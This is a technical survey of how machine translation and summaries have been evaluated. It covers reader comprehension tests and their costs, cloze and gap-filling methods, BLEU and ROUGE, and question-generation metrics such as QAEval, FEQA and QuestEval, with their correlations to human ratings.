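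White (1995) concluded in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* that 20 texts per language might be enough, because in the August results each system's scores varied as much over 100 texts as over 20. This doesn't follow, because the spread of individual scores depends on the system, the texts and the readers, and collecting more scores doesn't reduce it. More scores make the average more precise, and going from 20 texts to 100 cuts its standard error by more than half.

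White also concluded that ARPA could drop either adequacy or informativeness, since their scores resembled each other more than either resembled the fluency scores. Rajman and Hartley (2001) later reanalysed the French data in *Automatically predicting MT systems rankings compatible with Fluency, Adequacy or Informativeness scores*. The three measures agreed only loosely from document to document. For most systems the rank correlations were positive, but at confidence levels of only 50 to 60%, far below the usual 95%.

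The measures agreed much better when Rajman and Hartley ranked whole systems by their average scores. All three put the human translation first, Systran second and a system labelled "XS" last. But Candide ranked above two commercial systems, Globalink and Metal, on fluency and below them on adequacy and informativeness. (Rajman and Hartley's conclusion states this the wrong way round.) *Weighted N-gram model for evaluating Machine Translation output* (Babych, 2004) reports averages that confirm Candide's ranking on fluency and adequacy. Candide scored 0.455 on fluency, against 0.381 for Globalink and 0.382 for Metal, but 0.677 on adequacy, against 0.710 and 0.718.

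Rajman and Hartley tested the stability of these rankings by drawing 5,000 random samples of 100 documents from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and ranking the systems again each time. The original informativeness ranking came back in 41 to 43% of the samples, depending on how they combined the scores. The adequacy ranking came back in 57 to 65% and the fluency ranking in 49 to 78%. These figures understate the stability of all three rankings, because Globalink and Metal were nearly tied and a trivial change could swap them. When Rajman and Hartley kept only the differences that a statistical test supported, adequacy and informativeness ranked the five machine systems identically.

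Adequacy and fluency both ranked the human translation first, but informativeness did not. When Rajman and Hartley counted which of two translations scored higher on each document, informativeness placed Systran above the human translator and couldn't separate the human from Globalink or Metal. Informativeness has only seven possible scores per document, so a good machine translation will often tie with a human one, and one mistake by a reader can decide the comparison.

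### When a small difference is the right result

If two translations let readers answer the same questions, they may be equally useful, so a comprehension test that doesn't separate them isn't necessarily insensitive. A measure that ranks one above the other may be responding to something that doesn't affect understanding. When Pfafflin's readers could look back at the text, for instance, scores on her machine and human translations no longer differed significantly, although readers had a much lower opinion of the machine versions.

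How well this reply works depends on the evaluation's purpose. In 1992 Doddington estimated that perhaps 90% of work on evaluating machine translation was about whether a system was an effective tool, whereas ARPA wanted to know which algorithms to develop. For ARPA, an error that readers could repair still mattered, because it showed where an algorithm was weak.

A high F-ratio also doesn't show that a measure captures anything a reader needs. In the NIST report's French data, the word-overlap score BLEU had an F-ratio of 213, well above that of every human judgment. Even a count of commas could have a high F-ratio if systems consistently differed in how often they used them. Fluency separated Candide from Globalink and Metal more clearly than adequacy did, but an evaluator who relied on fluency would have picked Candide, which conveyed less.

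A test with too few answers will find no significant difference even between systems that are far apart. To claim that two systems are equally useful, an evaluator has to show that any difference is smaller than some margin that users would not notice. This takes about as much data as finding a difference. If both systems truly score about 76%, showing with 80% power that they are within 3 points of each other takes about 3,400 independent answers per system. The 600 answers of August 1994 could have supported a claim of equality to within about 7 points, and the 120 of January to within 16 points, which is nearly the whole distance between the best and worst French systems in that test.

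## What the test cost and why evaluators turned to other measures

Comprehension tests take a lot of work to prepare. Someone has to write the questions, specialists have to check them, trial readers have to answer them so that bad ones can be found, and a translator has to supply the text for the control group. Every new system then needs new readers, because nobody can take the same test twice. The expense of this work is probably only part of why the method lost ground to ratings and word-overlap scores, though evaluators often give it as the reason. Ratings were expensive too, and researchers also stopped using a test that needed no question writer.

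### The bill for one system

Orr and Small published what they paid their readers, which gives part of the bill for their study.

| | People | Pay each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial readers | 130 | $25 | $3,250 |
| Final readers | 384 | $20–25 | $7,680–9,600 |
| All readers | 514 | | $10,930–12,850 |

That was the cost of testing one translation system in 1960s dollars. US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so the readers would now cost more than $100,000. The total excludes the person who wrote 1,489 questions, the experts who reviewed them, and the Russian-reading specialists who corrected the human translations. The trial readers alone cost about $5 for each of the 635 questions that Orr and Small kept.

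In the final round, 384 students gave about 80,700 answers in about 1,870 hours. Including reading time, each answer took an average of 83 seconds and cost 10 to 12 cents. Telling apart two systems whose readers score 78% and 75% takes roughly 3,100 answers per system. At Orr and Small's rates, that is about $300 to $370 and 72 hours of readers' time per system. For a comparison of that size, preparing the questions costs far more than paying people to answer them.

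An evaluator could spread the cost of preparation by reusing the same questions. *Critical Study of Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Machine Translation* (Van Slype, 1979) reviewed the field for the European Commission, which had bought the Systran translation system and had to judge each new version. Van Slype found a fixed set of texts attractive but thought the Commission would probably have to rule it out, because developers could too easily adapt a system to those texts without improving it on any others.

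The human translation is another large expense. Sinaiko and Klare put a professional translator's output at about 3,000 words a day, so the 60,000 words in Orr and Small's three tests would take about 20 days to translate. Orr and Small avoided most of this work by using articles that already had a translation, an option Sinaiko and Klare did not have. Two expert translators worked separately on their passages, criticized each other's versions and wrote a joint one, which a Vietnamese linguist then reviewed. Other measures also carry this expense, since adequacy judges and word-overlap programs need a trusted translation for comparison.

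Marking multiple-choice answers takes almost no work. Sinaiko and Klare used fill-in answers, which only people who read Vietnamese could mark, and they recommended multiple choice to anyone who repeated the experiment. Forcada and colleagues used open questions, and someone had to give each answer one of five marks: 1 if it was complete, 0.75 if it added something wrong, 0.5 if it left something out, 0.25 if it did both, and 0 if it was wrong.

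### What a rating costs

Researchers in the 1960s tried comprehension tests partly because they were dissatisfied with ratings. Pfafflin began her study by noting that earlier researchers had found ratings of translation quality highly variable. People had considerable difficulty assigning them, and the ratings did not directly test whether anyone had understood the text.

Sinaiko and Klare had the same Vietnamese student pilots do three tasks, so the results can be compared directly. The pilots read a passage, rated its clarity from 1 to 9, and then took a comprehension test on it. They also took a cloze test, filling in deleted words, on a different passage. Each passage had four versions, which gave six pairs of versions to tell apart.

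| Measure | Minutes per 500-word passage | Pairs of versions it separated, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating | 4.1–5.7 (reading only) | 2 |
| Comprehension test | 14.6–17.6 (reading and answering) | at least 4 |
| Cloze test | 30.5–36.5 | 6 |

The rating took about a third as long as the comprehension test but distinguished fewer of the versions. It was weaker partly because the readers had rarely if ever used such a scale. Some ticked nothing, some ticked several points, and some gave high clarity ratings to passages on which they had scored zero in the test. The time saved by using ratings therefore depends partly on having judges who know how to use the scale.

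Large rating exercises are also expensive. In *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, White and Taylor (1998) described the ARPA evaluations, which White had helped to run, as costly. Because judgments of translation are subjective, the evaluators had needed many translations, controls, raters and separate decisions.

Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even simple manual judgments of summaries on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a US government evaluation, would take over 3,000 hours. Orr and Small's students spent a total of 2,400 to 2,900 hours on the trial and final tests. But the summary judgments covered far more systems (up to 18 in one part of the 2003 evaluation), so they took much less time per system.

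Ratings are more practical than comprehension tests for comparing many systems. One judge can rate every system's version of the same sentence, which also keeps differences between harsh and lenient judges from affecting the comparison. A reader taking a comprehension test can answer questions on only one version of a text, so comparing ten systems on the same texts takes ten times as many readers as testing one.

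Van Slype compared ratings with cloze tests, multiple-choice questionnaires and other tests of readers, and judged ratings the most effective for the Commission's purposes. He used "effective" for how well a method measured quality and "efficient" for its effectiveness relative to cost, so he was not simply choosing the cheapest method. He rejected tests of how well people perform a task with a translation partly because they were very expensive and partly because they work only for translations that people use to perform a task, such as maintaining equipment.

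His preferred scale had four points, which judges would apply to several hundred sentences in context. He thought that the best-known alternative, a nine-point scale by the psychologist John Carroll, measured style as well as intelligibility, so it marked down sentences that were perfectly clear. But judges took longer to read the sentences they rated lower on Carroll's scale, so the ratings reflected extra effort that a count of correct answers does not measure.

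### Cloze tests

A cloze test needs no question writer. The evaluator deletes words at regular intervals, and readers try to restore them. Wilson Taylor introduced the method in 1953 to measure how readable ordinary English texts were, and Crook and Bishop applied it to machine translation in 1965. They deleted every eighth word from human and machine translations and gave each version to a group of readers. The scores were consistent with the quality of the translations and with reading time. Somers and Wild (2000), in *Evaluating Machine Translation*, relied on a 1977 summary of Crook and Bishop's report because they could not find the original, which a fire at Tufts University had probably destroyed.

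Sinaiko and Klare deleted every fifth word from their texts. In a second experiment in 1973, Vietnamese readers restored 55% of the missing words in a human translation, 41% in edited machine output and 27% in unedited output. Somers and Wild describe these differences as statistically significant, although most differences in the experiment were not.

But a cloze test on the translation itself does not measure whether the translation is accurate. If a system turns "the company bought the factory" into "the company sold the factory," readers can fill in the blanks just as easily. This is a serious weakness in a replacement for comprehension questions.

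Cloze scores also depend heavily on how well the reader knows the language. When Sinaiko and Klare's Vietnamese pilots read the English original, they restored only about 19% of the missing words, compared with 56% for American pilots. On the comprehension test, they did about as well with the English as with the best Vietnamese translation. The English original ranked last on the cloze test and first on the comprehension test. Sinaiko and Klare explained that learners master nouns and verbs before articles and prepositions, and a cloze test deletes both kinds of word.

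Somers and Wild tried the method on three French web pages, about mobile phones, airline cooperation and a UNESCO programme for women in science. They compared a human translation with the output of three commercial systems that they had already judged good, average and poor. In a pilot with every fifth word missing, students had 300 blanks to fill. Several complained that the test was too hard or too boring, and others wrote nonsense. The researchers switched to every tenth word and offered a present for finishing.

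Twelve students then took the main test, each reading three texts from three different sources. The average scores put the four translations in the expected order, and all the gaps were significant except the one between the two weakest systems. Somers and Wild later say their samples were too small for reliable significance tests, so this result is encouraging at best. Giving half marks for plausible wrong words made almost no difference, so a program could do the scoring.

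They also found that the test stopped working below a certain text quality, because readers could not make sensible guesses and scores depended on chance factors such as where the blanks fell. In a related experiment, 16 Greek teachers and students of French read translations into French, and the results again showed little difference between the two weakest systems.

### Gap-filling with the translation as a hint

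Gap-filling, a newer version of the cloze test, solves the problem of translations that are fluent but wrong. The evaluator deletes words from a trusted human translation and shows the reader the machine's version as a hint. Forcada and colleagues give the example "In 2011, ____ was the president of the Green Party." Filling the gap is equivalent to answering the question "Who was the president of the Green Party in 2011?" If the machine translation has the wrong name, the reader will probably write the wrong name. A program can make the gaps and check the answers, so the evaluator needs only some readers and a human translation of a few sentences.

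Forcada and colleagues were the first to test the same translation systems with both gap-filling and comprehension questionnaires. They used English translations of German documents from Google Translate, Bing, Systran and a system they had built with Moses, an open-source toolkit. For the questionnaires, 30 staff and students at the University of Sheffield each answered three to five questions on six documents. Only one person read each version of a document, so each system's score came from between 108 and 180 answers.

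In the gap-filling test, 60 people each worked through 36 problems, one per document, spending about a minute on each. A program chose the most important sentence of each document and deleted 10% or 20% of its words. Some problems had no hint, and the others came with either the matching machine-translated sentence or the whole machine-translated document.

The program put most of the gaps where a statistical language model was least certain which word came next to its neighbours. The measure of uncertainty was entropy,

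H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to word x in that position. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and with eight equally likely words it is 3 bits. The program skipped punctuation and common function words, and never deleted two neighbouring content words. Readers without a hint restored 19.3% of these gaps, compared with 25.8% of gaps in random positions. The difference was not quite significant, but it suggested that the method left less room for guessing.

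| | Questionnaire | Gap-filling, exact word | Gap-filling, synonyms accepted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.3% | | | |
| Google | 75.3% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 0.306 |
| Bing | 70.9% | 61.8% | 79.5% | 0.281 |
| Systran | 68.0% | 56.9% | 76.5% | 0.203 |
| Moses | 59.4% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 0.241 |
| No translation | | 19.3% | 30.6% | |

Machine translation clearly helped, since readers with a hint filled about three times as many gaps as those without. Distinguishing the four systems was much harder. On the questionnaires, the only significant difference was the 16 points between Google and Moses, which is about the smallest difference the test could be expected to detect with so few answers. On gap-filling with exact words, Bing was significantly better than Moses and Systran, but no other difference was significant, even with 432 problems per system. Some readers were much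 better at the task than others.

The two methods ranked the systems almost identically, differing only in whether Google or Bing came first. This agreement is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four systems would be this close about one time in six. The two methods' scores for individual documents were only weakly related. Forcada and colleagues say the likely reasons are that each questionnaire score came from one reader and that the gap-filling sentence often had nothing to do with the questions.

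When the researchers accepted synonyms, Google and Systran were also significantly better than Moses. BLEU, however, ranks Systran below Moses. Forcada and colleagues note that BLEU tends to penalize systems like Systran, which relied partly on linguistic rules, more than human readers do.

In this study, gap-filling saved the work of writing, translating and marking questions, but it did not save money on readers. Each reader received a £10 gift certificate, so the gap-filling readers cost £600 and the questionnaire readers £300. Readers did no better with the whole document as a hint than with one sentence, so evaluators can use short problems, which are easy to give to crowd workers.

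### From ratings to BLEU, ROUGE and ranking

By the time of ARPA's 1994 evaluations, comprehension questions were one of three measures, alongside adequacy and fluency ratings. The next big change was a response to the time and expense of human evaluation in general. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002) wrote in *BLEU* that human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to see the effect of "daily changes" to their systems. They said human evaluators judged adequacy, fidelity and fluency, and did not mention comprehension tests.

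BLEU compares a candidate translation with one or more reference translations. It counts how many of the candidate's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference. A word gets credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, against a reference that contains it twice, scores 2/7 on single words. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, then

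BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B penalizes candidates that are shorter than the reference. It is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c the candidate length. With shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.08, a candidate longer than the reference scores 0.22. A 90-word candidate with the same shares and a 100-word reference scores 0.19.

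Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news stories translated by three commercial systems and two people. Ten English speakers and ten Chinese speakers rated 250 translations, five of each source sentence, from 1 to 5. The BLEU scores put the five translators in the same order as the English speakers' ratings did, and the difference was significant even between the two best systems, which scored 0.083 and 0.093.

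BLEU also gave the two human translators very different scores, but the Chinese speakers did not. One translator was not a native speaker of either language. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the Chinese speakers paid more attention to whether the translation conveyed the content, which is closer to what a comprehension test measures. The gap in BLEU scores may have reflected differences in style that did not affect the content.

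ROUGE did the same for summaries. Its basic form measures the share of the reference summary's word sequences that also appear in the candidate. Lin's example shows what this can miss. If the reference is "police killed the gunman," then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score, because each shares one of the reference's three two-word sequences, "the gunman." A reader of the second sentence would get the question "Who was killed?" wrong. Lin also offered a version of ROUGE that rewards words in the right order. It gives the two sentences 0.75 and 0.5, so a summary that reverses the event still gets half the maximum score.

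Lin checked ROUGE against human scores from the Document Understanding Conference, where judges had estimated how much of one human-written summary each candidate covered. Both ROUGE and the human scores therefore measured resemblance to a reference summary, and neither involved a reader who used the candidate to find something out.

Human evaluation continued in shared tasks, where many teams translate the same texts. Forcada and colleagues report that in 2016 and 2017 the official methods at WMT, the main annual competition for machine translation, were ranking, in which a judge puts several systems' translations of a sentence in order, and direct assessment, in which the judge scores how much of the meaning each translation conveys. Crowd workers could do this in large numbers, which gave WMT the amount of data that comprehension tests had usually lacked.

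Reeder's *In One Hundred Words or Less* criticized the 1994 ratings for ranking the systems but giving users and developers little information about what the systems could do with language. She tried a quick alternative, in which 50 people read the beginnings of translated articles and decided as soon as they could whether a person or a machine had written them. They needed about 18 words on average for the least fluent system and 38 for the most fluent. This method tests whether text looks machine-made, but readers can recognize a machine translation and still understand it.

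### Did cost kill the method?

Researchers stopped using comprehension tests for most purposes. Belz could find hardly any extrinsic evaluation in language technology by 2009, and in 2018 Forcada and colleagues still found it surprisingly uncommon to evaluate how useful machine translation was to people reading it for the gist. The work the tests required was probably not the main reason. Cloze tests need no question writer or expert marker, yet Somers and Wild found almost no reports of their use on machine translation between the early 1970s and 2000, which they thought strange for such a simple and objective method. Cloze tests did take readers a long time, which weakens the comparison, but the amount of work does not explain why evaluators replaced questions with ratings, which were also laborious.

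Low sensitivity explains more of the move to other measures than cost does. In ARPA's data, comprehension scores distinguished between systems less well than either kind of rating. Cost and sensitivity are hard to separate, however, because a less sensitive test needs more answers to detect the same difference, and each answer costs money. On a fixed budget, ratings could usually detect smaller differences, because one judge could compare all the systems and rate dozens of sentences in the time a reader took to answer a few questions. This advantage depends on the judges, as Sinaiko and Klare's pilots showed.

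Developers' need for daily scores explains the success of BLEU, but it explains less about why evaluators turned away from comprehension tests. At Orr and Small's pace, detecting a three-point difference took 72 hours of reading per system. A team that wanted such a test every working day would need nine full-time readers, and would soon need many more people who had not yet seen the texts. But daily ratings by human judges were impractical too. BLEU replaced all human evaluation in day-to-day development, and ratings survived as the standard for checking BLEU. By then comprehension tests had already lost that role. Van Slype had recommended ratings over them in 1979, and White had suggested in 1995 that ARPA could drop either adequacy or the comprehension test.

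The remaining reason is that the funders of evaluations often did not want to know how useful a translation was to a particular reader. White and Taylor explain that ARPA's evaluations tried to remove assumptions about end use, because the agency wanted to compare the core algorithms of very different systems. A comprehension test always involves some reader and some set of questions, which is a disadvantage if the aim is to ignore them. Van Slype likewise advised the Commission against measuring usability, arguing that only the final user can say which parts of a text matter.

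White and Taylor's own project suggests that this explanation is at least partly right. A few years after the ARPA evaluations, when the question had become what translations were good enough for, they went back to readers. They listed six tasks that government analysts do with translated documents, in the order they expected, from least to most tolerant of errors: publishing, summarizing, extracting facts, ranking documents by importance, finding relevant documents and throwing out irrelevant ones. They planned to have analysts judge whether each translation was good enough for their own task, then perform a similar task with the translations. The second step was necessary because people tend to say they can work with a document even when they can't.

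To avoid paying readers to repeat the exercise for every new system, White and Taylor planned to identify the translation errors that made a text unusable for each task and build a short set of Japanese test phrases that tended to cause them. They would then score a system's translations of those phrases to predict which tasks its output could support.

Cost therefore seems to have mattered mostly because of these other causes. Evaluators did pay for human judgment on a large scale when it answered their question. Comprehension tests answered a question that few of their sponsors had, and were less precise on the question the sponsors did have.

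### Studies that kept using questions

Some evaluators kept using reading-comprehension tests after BLEU became available. Lincoln Laboratory ran its tests on Arabic between 2005 and 2009, for sponsors who wanted to know what English speakers could do with a translation. Forcada and colleagues describe several smaller studies from the following years.

Berka, Černý and Bojar (2011) collected short English paragraphs on various subjects, had several systems translate them into Czech, and asked readers yes/no questions in Czech. Accuracy differed between systems. Yes/no questions are quick to write and need no skilled marker, but a reader who guesses will get about half of them right, so each answer is weaker evidence about the translation than one to a four-option question.

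Weiss and Ahrenberg (2012) tested Polish-to-English translation with only two documents and found fewer correct answers on the text with more errors. That year, Stymne and colleagues used comprehension questions to check whether eye-tracking could reveal errors in English-to-Swedish translations. Readers gave more correct answers with one system's output than with the human translation, but they were more confident in their answers with the human translation.

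Scarton and Specia (2016) reduced the cost of preparation by borrowing questions, as Tomita and colleagues had done with the TOEFL. They took 108 documents, with an average of 8.8 questions each, from a collection of reading exercises for learners of German. They had the questions professionally translated into English and ran the documents through four translation systems. The set contains about 950 questions, more than Orr and Small kept from all their trials. Forcada and colleagues drew their questionnaires from it, and an evaluator who wants to test another German-to-English system on it has to pay only for readers and marking.

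## Automatic question generation and answering before large language models

An evaluator who borrows a question set still has to pay readers. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers tried to remove that cost too, by training one model to write questions and another to answer them. Most of them evaluated summaries. Newer metrics, such as those of Fernandes and colleagues and Ki and colleagues, use large language models instead, because one model can do both jobs from written instructions. The older metrics are still useful for comparison, and researchers retested some of them on long documents in 2026.

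Two developments made the older metrics possible. The first was SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, with the answers marked in the text. The second was pretrained language models such as BERT, BART and T5, which had learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text and needed only a little more training for a particular task. Researchers could train such a model on SQuAD to answer questions or to write a question for a given answer.

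### The pipeline

Most of the metrics follow the same five steps.

1. **Pick answer phrases.** A program goes through one of the two texts and marks names or noun phrases.
2. **Write a question for each phrase.** A model gets the sentence with the phrase marked and writes a question that the phrase answers. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, give the example "Sally was born in 1958." With "1958" marked, the question is "When was Sally born?"
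3. **Answer the questions from the other text.** A model reader either copies out a few words as its answer or reports that the text contains none.
4. **Compare the answers.** The program checks the model reader's answer against the phrase from step 1.
5. **Average.** The score is the average over all the questions.

### Two directions

The choice of text in step 1 determines which errors the test can detect. Take this invented pair:

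> Source: "On Monday the ferry Kestrel carried 40 passengers from Oban to Mull."
>
> Candidate: "On Tuesday the ferry Kestrel sailed to Mull in heavy rain."

| Question | Source | Candidate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Written from the source* | | | |
| When did the Kestrel sail to Mull? | Monday | Tuesday | no |
| Which ferry sailed to Mull? | Kestrel | Kestrel | yes |
| How many passengers did it carry? | 40 | no answer | no |
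| Where did it sail from? | Oban | no answer | no |
| Where did it sail to? | Mull | Mull | yes |
| **Coverage** | | | **2 of 5** |
| *Written from the candidate* | | | |
| When did the Kestrel sail to Mull? | Monday | Tuesday | no |
| Which ferry sailed to Mull? | Kestrel | Kestrel | yes |
| Where did it sail to? | Mull | Mull | yes |
| What was the weather like? | no answer | heavy rain | no |
| **Factual consistency** | | | **2 of 4** |

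Both sets of questions reveal that the day is wrong. Only those from the source reveal that the candidate left out the passengers and the port, and only those from the candidate reveal that it added the rain. A summary that copies one unimportant sentence from a long article would have perfect factual consistency and almost no coverage.

The first widely cited metrics measured coverage. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) introduced APES in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*. APES makes fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting one name at a time from a reference summary, so "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL" produces three questions. The score is the share of blanks that a model reader fills correctly from the candidate summary. On news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, two summarizers scored 38% and 40%, and the human summaries scored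 85.5%. The questions came from those same human summaries, so their score fell short of 100% mostly because the model reader made mistakes even when the text contained the answer.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, 2019) made the blanks in the source article instead, so their metric, later known as SummaQA, needs no human summary. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, 2020) went back to reference summaries with QAEval. Because many summaries contain few names, QAEval uses full questions about every noun phrase. Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues (*Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions*, 2021) applied the same approach to translation with MTEQA, which takes its questions from a reference translation.

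To look for factual errors, two metrics from 2020, FEQA and QAGS, reversed the direction and generated questions from the summary. Durmus and colleagues, who introduced FEQA, cite studies in which about 30% of generated summaries contained unsupported information. One summary of a news story about the world's oldest person, who had died a few weeks after turning 117, gave her date of birth in 1898 as the date of her death. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, in which a model answers each question from both the summary and the source, and a program compares the two answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later tested alternatives for each step of this kind of metric and combined the best ones.

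Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, joined the two directions:

precision = average word overlap between the two answers, for questions from the candidate

recall = Σ w(1 − u) / Σ w, for questions from the source

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here u is the probability the model reader gives to "no answer", and w is the weight of a question. In the ferry example, precision is 2 out of 4. Recall counts any answer, right or wrong, so "Tuesday" earns credit. If all questions have equal weight and the reader is certain, recall is 3 out of 5 and the final score is 55%.

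The weights are meant to determine what a summary should contain. A second model learns them from articles with human summaries, and a question counts as important if the human summary answers it. The metric therefore needs no reference summary for a new article, but its standard of importance still comes from the editors who wrote the training summaries. Learning the weights made little difference, as the average correlation with human ratings was 0.331 with equal weights and 0.335 with learned ones.

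| Metric | Questions from | Answers from | Answer phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| APES | reference summary | candidate | names |
| SummaQA | source | candidate | names |
| QAEval | reference summary | candidate | noun phrases |
| MTEQA | reference translation | candidate | key phrases and names |
| FEQA | candidate | source | names and noun phrases |
| QAGS | candidate | source and candidate | names and noun phrases |
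| QAFactEval | candidate | source | noun phrases |
| QuestEval | source and candidate | the other text | names and nouns |

### Comparing answers

A human marker knows that "56" and "fifty-six" are the same answer, but a program needs a rule for comparing answers. The strictest rule is exact match, which scores identical answers 1 and all others 0. The usual alternative is word-level F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model reader's words that also appear in the expected answer, and R is the share of the expected answer's words that the reader gave.

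The table applies the formula to answer pairs from these studies, counting every word.

| Expected answer | Model reader's answer | Should they match? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the President of the United States Donald Trump | Donald Trump | yes | 0.4 |
| ancient Egypt | six separate catacombs | yes, both are correct | 0 |
| Tchaikovsky | Tchaikovski | yes | 0 |
| Tchaikovsky | Beethoven | no | 0 |
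| Faisal Khan | Usman Khan | no | 0.5 |

In a summary that Wang and colleagues examined, the program gave a knife attacker the wrong first name, and that name gets the highest score.

How often this matters depends on the texts. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions on one-sentence news summaries and found that in 8% of cases both answers were right but their wording differed too much to match under F1. Deutsch and colleagues found a much bigger problem when they compared summaries by different writers. One of them marked the model reader's answers by hand, counting only cases where the summary contained an answer and the model reader gave one. On summaries from a 2008 US government evaluation, 84% of these answers were correct, but only 31% matched exactly, and the average F1 was 47%.

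For coverage, Scialom and colleagues credited any answer instead of comparing it with the expected one, which is why "Tuesday" counted in the ferry example. They kept F1 for factual consistency, where the metric should detect wrong answers. In a later version of MTEQA, Krubiński and colleagues compared sequences of characters instead of words, which gives credit for "Tchaikovski" but still can't match "56" to "fifty-six."

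Fabbri and colleagues used a learned scorer trained on 40,000 human judgments of whether an answer was right. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50%. Their metric scored 68.4% with exact match, 71.7% with F1, and 77.5% with their best learned scorer. An earlier learned scorer reached 71.8%, about the same as F1, so the improvement came from the newer scorer's stronger language model.

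### Which step limits the score

Deutsch and colleagues examined QAEval step by step. They judged the first step, choosing which phrases to ask about, against the Pyramid Method, in which human judges list the facts in several reference summaries, weight them by importance, and check which ones the candidate contains. Questions about names covered only 57% of those facts, but questions about noun phrases covered 91%, so choosing the phrases was not the main problem.

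One of the researchers wrote questions by hand for the same phrases, and scores based on the model's questions agreed with human ratings at least as well as scores based on the handwritten ones. The model's questions were long and clumsy because it tended to copy most of the original sentence. One question about who had filed a lawsuit included both the date of filing and the date of an inauguration. The researchers thought such questions could confuse a layman, but that the extra words might help the model answering them find the right place in the summary. Fabbri and colleagues also got their best results from a question-writing model that copied heavily. Its questions averaged 17 words or word pieces, against about 10 for the other models.

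The weak steps were answering the questions and comparing the answers. The model reader's F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions was 92 out of 100 on Wikipedia articles but only 52 on the 2008 summaries. Only 14% of the questions had an answer in the candidate summary, so the reader had many opportunities to give an answer that wasn't in the text.

To estimate the damage, the researchers had people do these two steps instead, using summaries by four systems. The table gives the correlation between QAEval's scores for individual summaries and human ratings.

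| Who answers | Who compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | F1 | 0.31 |
| Human | F1 | 0.43 |
| Model | Human | 0.44 |
| Human | Human | 0.58 |

The Pyramid Method reached 0.63 on the same summaries, and the best version of ROUGE reached 0.34. The experiment covered only ten sets of documents, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The same replacements made no clear difference on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, where the model reader had done better to begin with.

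Fabbri and colleagues seem to contradict this. They started from the best version of QAFactEval, changed one component at a time, and concluded that the model reader was not the bottleneck.

| Component | Best choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer phrases | 77.5% | 66.4% (names only) |
| Question writer | 77.5% | 67.0% |
| Model reader | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Answer comparison | 77.5% | 68.4% (exact match) |
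| Checks for unanswerable questions | 77.5% | 67.4% (no checks) |

But in this experiment the same model always decided whether a question was answerable, and the researchers varied only the model that gave the answer. The last row tests that decision, which had gone badly in QAEval, and removing the checks lowered the score by ten points. The two studies therefore agree that recognizing a missing answer is critical and that choosing which words to copy out matters less.

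In the story about the oldest person, for example, a model reader that has to say when she died may well pick the only full date in the article, her date of birth. That answer matches the summary, so the metric misses the error. A reader that can reply "no answer" would catch it.

Errors can come from the candidate text as well as from the metric's own steps, because a question generated from a false statement can assume that the statement is true.

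### Systems, single summaries and ROUGE

Researchers judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings, and they calculate this in two ways. At the summary level, they correlate the scores and ratings of all the systems' summaries of one article, then average the result over articles. At the system level, they average each system's scores and ratings over all articles, then correlate the averages. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other, as QAEval did.

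| | 2008 evaluation: systems | 2008 evaluation: summaries | CNN/*Daily Mail*: systems | CNN/*Daily Mail*: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval (F1) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| APES | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Pyramid Method | 0.90 | 0.59 | | |

QAEval was better than ROUGE at ranking systems on both collections and matched the Pyramid Method on the first. It was no better than ROUGE at judging a single summary. Deutsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of questions. A summary's score is based on about 110 questions and a system's on more than 5,000, which is enough for random errors to cancel out.

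The same effect made ARPA's comprehension scores noisy with six answers per passage, but here extra answers take almost no effort to produce. Averaging reduces only random errors, though. If a model reader finds answers more easily in copied sentences than in reworded ones, systems that copy will keep their advantage however many questions there are. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using QAEval alongside ROUGE because the two are only moderately correlated and seem to measure different things.

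The choice between the two calculations can also change which metric looks better. Eyal and colleagues pooled the summaries of all the document sets and reported that, on one topic of a 2011 evaluation, APES agreed with Pyramid scores slightly better than ROUGE did (0.608 against 0.599 for the best version of ROUGE). When Deutsch and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for each set and averaged the results, the figures were 0.61 for APES and 0.70 to 0.74 for the versions of ROUGE.

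The question-based metrics had a clearer advantage on factual consistency. QAGS correlated at 0.55 with human judgments on 235 CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1. Durmus and colleagues reported 0.32 for FEQA and 0.13 for the best version of ROUGE on the same kind of news. On XSum, a collection of BBC stories with heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, FEQA fell to 0.26 and ROUGE to about zero. The correlation for QAGS there was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1, a gap that could easily be chance with 239 summaries.

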